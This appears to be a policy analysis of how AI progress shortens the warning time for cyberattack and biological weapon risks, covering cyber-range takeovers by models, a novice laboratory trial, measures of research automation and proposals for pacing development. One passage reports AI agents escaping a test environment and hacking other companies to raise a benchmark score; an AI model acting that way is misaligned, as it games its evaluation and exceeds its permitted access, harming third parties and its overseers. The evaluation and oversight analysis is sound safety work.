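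AI can also weaken a protection while people are installing it. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attack would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. The standards remain usable, but Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in them. If a later attack were practical, defenders would have to redo part of the response.

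Better forecasting helps by giving decision-makers an earlier warning. In the example with doubled progress, a reliable forecast three months before models cross the early-warning threshold would raise the margin from minus three months to zero, as much as cutting the response time from nine months to six. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that if forecasting is easier to automate than the ability to build weapons of mass destruction, faster AI research could leave defenders better prepared at each level of danger. But it warns that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. Rapid progress could also push officials into hasty or unenforceable restrictions.

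The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes that gap as growing fast. This suggests that AI has not yet helped defenders enough to offset the faster progress, although the institute's judgment covers many risks, and defenders may be keeping up better on some of them.

The encryption discoveries are the best recent evidence for the more hopeful view, because AI found the weaknesses for people who wanted to fix them. This early warning depends on companies continuing to look for weaknesses. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the AI companies stop their cryptographic research and has proposed rules for future work. Stopping reduces the risk that dangerous methods leak from those companies, but Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, considers the halt unwise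 and expects it to fail. The halt would also give defenders less warning if researchers elsewhere carried on and found the next weakness first.

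## Warning time for cyberattack and biological weapon capabilities

Almost all the work of a cyberattack happens on computers. Attackers look for a flaw in a system, write a program that exploits it and move through the network, and AI can speed up each of these steps. Someone who wants a biological weapon can also read and plan on a computer, but then needs a laboratory, materials and practical skills. There is therefore much less warning time for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, even though the same AI models contribute to both.

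### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A takeover involves 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

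AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. The run counts below are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

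| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about seven months after the April result. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

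*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that a real outsider would have had to break into first. But the network lacked the neglected old equipment that makes many real companies easier to attack.

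The absence of defenders may matter most. In two US government exercises, testers gained far-reaching control at two critical infrastructure organisations. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a security team can help without guaranteeing protection.

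Tests on real software and hardware show a smaller advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model evaluation company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The capability probably existed well before AISI's report. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by early September, about five months after the April result. If the released model was as capable as the one AISI tested, it was on sale with this capability for almost three months before outsiders had these results. Building a hard enough test took much of that time.

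Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold. A model can reach this threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. AISI's results later supported that rating. A government that had acted on the company's notice would have gained about three months over one that waited for the independent test.

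### How fast organisations repair flaws

Seven months might be enough time to prepare if organisations repaired known flaws promptly. But the credit-rating company Moody's found that they take a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are already using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

The telecoms company Verizon gives a lower median repair time of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The news site CyberScoop also reports that the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38%. The median therefore probably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed.

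AI did not cause this slowness, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

A survey of 1,293 firms appears to show even longer delays. Mirko Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that between 86% and 97% of the firms' unrepaired critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. Counting only open flaws exaggerates the typical delay, because a flaw fixed within a week is unlikely to be open on the day of the count.

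Attackers are much quicker. The security company Rapid7 found that they exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), by the security vendor CrowdSec, covers 332 exploited flaws. Attacks began within a day of the flaw's publication for 36% of them, within a week for 63% and within a month for 85%.

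Google's security researchers instead measure the time between a patch's release and the start of attacks. On average, attacks began 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Most of that drop happened before AI models could do much of this work.

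All three sets of figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, and CrowdSec's record the first attack anywhere on its network. A particular organisation may have weeks longer, or may never face an attack through that flaw. An organisation that wants to be safe from the first wave can still use them to work out its margin for a single flaw:

3 days − 43 days = −40 days

With Moody's repair time, the margin is −84 days. Organisations would have to make repairs 14 to 29 times as fast to bring the margin to zero. In the earlier example of a nine-month response, the middle factors for AI made the whole response only 1.3 times as fast.

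Meanwhile, the amount of repair work is growing. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of flaws doubled in 2026. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in a speech that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If an organisation could only just keep up before and its own share of the work also doubled, it would now fall a month further behind every month. Fixing these flaws makes users safer in the long run, but until they install the updates, attackers can also learn from each announcement where to look.

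Actual attacks have increased more slowly than the models' abilities. In September the NCSC had seen no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of repairs. By 24 November it was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Rapid7 found that attackers had used AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, although investigators may not always be able to tell.

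### The usable margin for cyberattack

Most attackers can't yet use a model like the ones AISI tested, because the public versions have safeguards. They could once a similar open-weight model is released, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

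An estimate of the margin needs these assumptions:

1. The danger begins when attackers have an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy.
2. GPT-6 Astra, released by early September 2026, was the first closed model with this ability.
3. Open-weight models catch up four to seven months later, between January and April 2027.
4. An organisation needs five months to secure its network, the time AISI took to design, build and secure Zero Energy.

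| When the organisation starts | Warning time (months) | Usable margin (months) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, after the first success | 9 to 12 | +4 to +7 |
| September 2026, at GPT-6 Astra's release | 4 to 7 | −1 to +2 |
| December 2026, after AISI's report | 1 to 4 | −4 to −1 |

An organisation that waited for proof that models could defeat good defences is therefore probably too late, while one that acted on the April result had time to spare. The response time is optimistic, because AISI was building a small network from scratch and had no staff whose work could be disrupted. A large company with old systems could easily need a year, in which case even one that started in April would, at best, finish just in time.

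The end of the warning time is uncertain too. AISI warns that its findings do not predict whether open-weight developers can match the unusually large advances that closed models made in April. If open-weight developers need ten months, the danger begins in July 2027, and an organisation that starts in December has two months to spare. But the warning time could already be over if attackers steal a closed model or find a reliable way around its safeguards, because they would not have to wait for an open one.

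AISI has not yet reported how often the models succeed against a network with active defenders, and that figure would change this estimate most. Zero Energy already followed many of the recommended practices, so an organisation that copied it would still be vulnerable to these models. If a competent security team stopped most of the attacks, organisations with such a team would not have reached the danger point, and their warning time could be much longer than the table shows. If the models succeeded as often as before, even the positive margins would be of little use, because the protection would not work.

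### What novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

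For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled work with viruses. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

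Some of the other results favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and its members tended to get further through the procedures they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

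The null result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make it unlikely that the models tested have a very large effect.

The study is less informative about the models of December 2026. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was released only two weeks before the study ended. Those models often made mistakes when participants asked them to analyse biological data or choose materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised tools make far fewer of these errors. Users have also had another year to learn how to get good answers, and they had room to improve, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an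 image for a model to examine.

The trial was easier than a real project in other ways too. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps. Someone who completed the core tasks would still have been far from having a weapon.

### Anthropic's thresholds and sudden jumps

Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

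This is compatible with the trial's null result. The models are more than a year newer, and a company can decide to take precautions before anyone has shown that novices succeed in a laboratory. The higher threshold also concerns people trying to design a new weapon, who would probably include trained biologists. They wouldn't be held back by a lack of manual skills, as the novices were.

A sudden jump in ability could leave little time between the two thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

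Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If models normally took 12 months to get from the lower biology threshold to the higher one, a jump of that size would shorten that to five months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead, so jumps this large may be unusual. Biology also may not follow the same pattern as cyber.

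Testing can also miss improvements made to a model after it was tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later version of Mythos Preview that took over a cyber range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. The later version also solved a second range that the earlier one had never completed. A company that tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore underestimate the released model's capabilities.

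### The usable margin for biological weapons

Suppose that a small group of novices starts work in September 2026, when Anthropic published its judgement on the lower threshold, and that officials begin to prepare at the same time. The trial gives a rough basis for the laboratory component. Without AI, 6.6% of participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks. If every further eight weeks offered the same chance, the average time to success would be:

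8 weeks / 0.066 ≈ 121 weeks, or 28 months

This estimate is crude because people improve with practice and a real project would be harder than the trial. If AI makes success 1.32 times as likely, the average time falls by the same factor. The table's no-AI figures for desk research and production are invented. The speed-up factors for those two stages are the middle values estimated earlier.

| Component | Months without AI | Speed-up factor | Months with AI |
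|---|---|---|---|
| Desk research | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Laboratory work | 28 | 1.32 | 21 |
| Production | 12 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Total | 52 | | 37 |

The COVID-19 vaccines, a favourable precedent for the response time, took about 22 months to go from idea to 20% uptake in poorer countries. That leaves a usable margin of 37 − 22 = 15 months.

The positive margin applies only to protection that officials can prepare without knowing which disease to expect. Vaccine developers usually need to know the disease, and if they can't start until the first people fall ill, they have no warning time and the margin is −22 months, however slowly the attackers worked. The estimate also leaves out trained biologists, who could finish the laboratory work much sooner, and any group that started before September.

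The margin in this estimate depends most on the share of novices who succeed in the laboratory. Before the trial, biology experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The next table uses their forecast and the 40.4% that Hong and colleagues had planned for, and keeps the other components unchanged.

| Novices who succeed in eight weeks | Laboratory work (months) | Total (months) | Usable margin (months) |
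|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% (the trial's rate without AI × 1.32) | 21 | 37 | +15 |
| 27% | 7 | 23 | +1 |
| 40.4% | 5 | 21 | −1 |

If late-2026 models have raised the success rate to the level forecasters expected of the 2025 models, almost all of the margin is gone. Making desk research instant would remove only six months of it. Repeating the trial with current models would therefore improve the estimate more than further testing their knowledge of biology.

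## Which signs to watch and how to gain time to respond

The speed-up factors used so far describe late 2026, and some could be out of date within months. The last step of the estimate is therefore to keep measuring, so that forecasters notice when the lag shrinks. Officials also need to decide in advance how to respond if it does.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. None follows automation perfectly, so they work best in combination. The table covers five that bear on the speed of research. The last column lists reasons each could change or stay the same regardless of what happens to the lag.

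| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Software logs the hours spent on coding, experiments, checking and other work | More checking may mean that AI produces more work, or worse work |
| Staff surveys | Researchers say how much AI speeds up each kind of task | People judge their own speed badly |
| Capital share | Divide spending on computing by total research spending | Bigger training runs raise it without any automation |
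| Use of computing power | Record how much goes to running AI models inside the company | Agents can run for hours and achieve nothing |
| Computing efficiency | Compare the computing needed for a fixed test score with last year's | Models may have seen the test questions in training |

The capital share shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on everything else, mostly staff. Its capital share, the part of the total spent on computing, is 67%. If it then spends four times as much on computing, to train a larger model, and twice as much on everything else, the share rises to 80%, even if AI does none of the research. A forecaster would have more reason to suspect automation if the extra computing power went to running AI agents for the company's own researchers.

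Staff surveys are easy to run, but companies have relied on them too heavily. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate research. The models had already reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a no.

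Sixteen answers are too few to rule out much. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said AI could not do their jobs, as many as 17% of the whole staff might think it could (at 95% confidence). METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Measures of output have the opposite problem, because they can rise far ahead of results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Yet three months later, Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development work, according to Anthropic's own index.

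### Measuring the lag itself

A company can automate much of its research without bringing any product to users sooner, so a forecaster also needs measures of the time between a start date and an end date.

The most familiar sign is the time from paper to product. The fixed-period comparison that corrects for truncation in patent studies also works here, with products in place of patent citations. Secrecy is harder to correct for. If a company develops a method for two years and publishes it on the day the product comes out, the measured lag is zero, even though development was no faster than before. Internal records give a better start date where companies will share them.

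The time between a model's internal use and its release shows how far outsiders are behind. METR's acceleration assessment used the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model and did not plan to release it.

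Leaving unreleased models out of the average time in internal use makes outsiders look better informed than they are. Suppose a company releases one model after six weeks of internal use and another after ten, and has used a third for 40 weeks without releasing it. The average is eight weeks for the released models but almost 19 weeks, and still growing, for all three.

The usable margin depends most on the time between the early-warning threshold and the capability threshold. To measure that time, a developer has to record when its models cross each threshold and keep the definitions fixed in between. This is hard at present. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a developer changes a threshold after its models cross the early-warning one, the measured time reflects both the change and the models' progress.

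### Setting an early-warning threshold

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a Forethought research note, starts by setting the threshold for dangerous capability at AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four months and fall to an eighth within a year. Davidson thinks tripling the pace would probably require AI that can do more than three quarters of AI research tasks, and that progress might soon become much faster.

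The early warning sign is software progress at twice the old pace. Davidson's main rule is that a company should act if it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. The long period makes a false alarm from a lucky streak less likely. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

A longer period also delays the alarm, because it averages the current pace with earlier, slower months. The table shows how many months of warning the alarm gives before the pace reaches three times the old pace, assuming the pace grows by a constant percentage each month.

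| Time for the pace to double | If officials knew the current pace | Six-month rule | 18-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| One year | 7 | 4 | −1 |
| Six months | 3.5 | 1 | −4 |

A negative number means the alarm comes after the danger has begun. If the pace doubles within a year, the 18-month rule is useless as a warning, and the six-month rule leaves about four months. Davidson wants companies to measure every two months, and waiting for the next measurement could take up half of that time.

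Davidson recognises that the rule would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, and adds a second warning sign, a test of research tasks that AI must do alone. A company might argue that a model which fails more than half of ten such tasks can't speed up progress much. The test only has to rule out a large speed-up, not measure its size. Companies need to replace it with a harder one as models approach the pass mark, and Anthropic's reliance on 16 employees shows what can happen when a company runs out of hard tests.

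Anthropic uses a threshold of its own. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, models reach the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also reach it if both of these conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
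2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

The word "plausible" makes the second condition fairly easy to meet. Researchers still dispute how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, but the company wouldn't have to settle that dispute before acting.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because it covers all progress and not just software. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, which makes training 9 times as effective. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years' worth of software progress in one year.

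In this example, Anthropic's threshold comes at the point where Davidson thinks the danger begins. A company that wants to prepare before then needs a lower threshold. The policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

### When a measurement falls close to the threshold

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated in the public version that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the factor might plausibly have exceeded two overall.

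METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied progress at 1.97 times the old pace, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At 1.97 times the old pace, a year's progress takes only about three days longer than at twice the pace. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said these models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, but METR found it plausible that they already had.

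When a measurement is this close to a threshold, the true value could be on either side. Suppose the measured pace varies around the true pace with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true pace is 2.1, 37% of measurements will still be below 2. To detect a true pace of 2 at least 95% of the time, the company would have to act on any measurement above 1.5. But it would then also act in 63% of cases when the true pace is 1.6, and in 25% when it is 1.3.

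No trigger avoids both false alarms and missed warnings, so the choice depends on which would do more harm. A false alarm that only leads to extra testing does little harm, so a trigger of 1.5 makes sense for extra testing. An unnecessary pause in development does far more, which justifies waiting for better evidence. A company should also publish its estimate with the range around it, because reporting only that the trigger has not been reached hides how close the estimate was.

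Better data can also change an estimate quickly. Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date the risk report covered. In the earlier example with doubled progress, models take six months to go from the early-warning threshold to the capability threshold. An official who waited for the outside review would lose more than half of that time.

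### What each way of gaining time can add

Officials can lengthen the warning time or shorten the response. Suppose, as before, that the two thresholds are six months apart and the response takes nine months, but officials now learn of the first crossing two months late. They have four months of warning, so their margin is 4 − 9 = −5 months. The table shows the effect of each of four measures on its own, using invented durations.

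| Measure | Effect | New margin (months) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the crossing at once | Two more months of warning | −3 |
| Defenders do four months of the work beforehand | Response four months shorter | −1 |
| The developer delays public release by two months | Two more months, but only against misuse by the public | −3 |
| All leading developers pause for three months | Three more months of warning | −2 |

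Together, prompt reporting and advance work bring the margin to plus one month without slowing AI. But if the pace doubles again halfway between the thresholds, the margin is minus half a month even with both measures, and only a delay or a pause could make up the shortfall.

Reporting duties are the least burdensome measure. In its policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. But the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be long after employees begin using the model.

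Reports can also reveal problems that outsiders would not have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the August report, which disclosed that the filters had been off from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of the gap four months after it ended. Officials also need staff who can read such reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the new information but mentions having to read 186 pages of it.

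The main objection to reporting is that details about faster research help rivals speed up their own. Anthropic gave METR this reason for its redactions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Officials would see each company's figures, but the public would have to trust the officials' totals.

Building defences in advance requires no agreement with rivals and takes nothing away from users. Davidson's list of protections includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, monitoring of AI systems that work on their successors, and approval by an outside body before a company rapidly improves its models. This work takes time and money, and the danger may never arrive or may take a form the defences don't fit. A company that puts its best engineers on security has fewer of them for products.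 Still, work that protects against many threats, such as installing software updates faster, is unlikely to be wasted.

Delayed release is already happening. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. The public got it on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

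Delaying release keeps the model from criminals, but also from doctors, programmers and most of the people who could use it to find and repair weaknesses. It doesn't protect against theft or slow research inside the company, where the model can help build its successor. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly even though it kept Model 2 to itself. A long delay could therefore widen the gap between what the company can do and what outsiders know it can do.

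### Pacing development

Deliberate pacing means holding back the development of more capable AI, not just its release. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on methods and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication (MINT Research, *Regulation and Frontier Governance*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

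Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the AI workers' open letter as a request for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter does not call for a slowdown now. The signatures show that many insiders take fast automation seriously. They are weaker evidence of how fast it will come, because employees who expected slow progress had less reason to sign.

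A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers may have to pace AI to give society enough time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

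The title of the Axios article refers to a situation in which every company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each gains by carrying on whatever the others do. When one company pauses alone, the time it gains for everyone else is limited:

time gained = the smaller of the pause and the company's lead over its closest rival

If a developer leads its nearest rival by two months, a three-month pause delays the danger by only two months and leaves the rival a month ahead. Anthropic argues in its policy that if responsible developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Davidson's proposal for company speed limits also makes an exception for a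 company that is falling behind a less cautious competitor. If several companies are close in capability, these exceptions could cancel most of the promised delay.

An agreement between companies or countries would need a way to check that everyone keeps to it. MINT Research describes an exchange in which Brad Carson, replying to an essay by Brendan McCord, interprets pacing as requiring official approval for training runs above a certain amount of computing. Carson's precedents include the US drug regulator and the committee that screens foreign investments. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a limit on ideas because large computing centres are hard to hide.

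But faster software progress weakens any fixed limit on computing. In Davidson's example, after a year at the old pace, a developer could use half as much computing to train a model the limit was meant to cover. After a year at three times that pace, the developer would need only an eighth as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary projects under it.

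Pacing also delays the benefits of AI, including new treatments and better tools for defenders. A three-month pause might mean waiting three months longer for everything the next models would make possible, with no benefit if the alarm was false. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that slowing development would likely be good if it could be done effectively, but describes the barriers to controlling the technology as even greater than the company admits.

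The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, favours if-then pacing, in which development slows only if certain conditions arise. Davidson's 18-month rule works this way, because a company that triggers it must pause unless its protections are in place. With this approach, people keep the benefits of AI until there is a specific reason to give some up, and companies can argue about the conditions before they have money at stake on a particular model.

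The main weakness of this approach is that the condition may be met too late, as it would be under the 18-month rule if the pace doubled within a year. Negotiating an international agreement after that would add further delay. According to MINT Research, Hammond, who supports pacing, expects daily leaps in capability to replace today's cycles of three to six months. If that is even partly right, governments have to build and test the tools to check compliance before the condition is met. They could start extra testing and confidential reporting at a measured pace of 1.5, and reserve a joint pause for stronger evidence that the pace has doubled.
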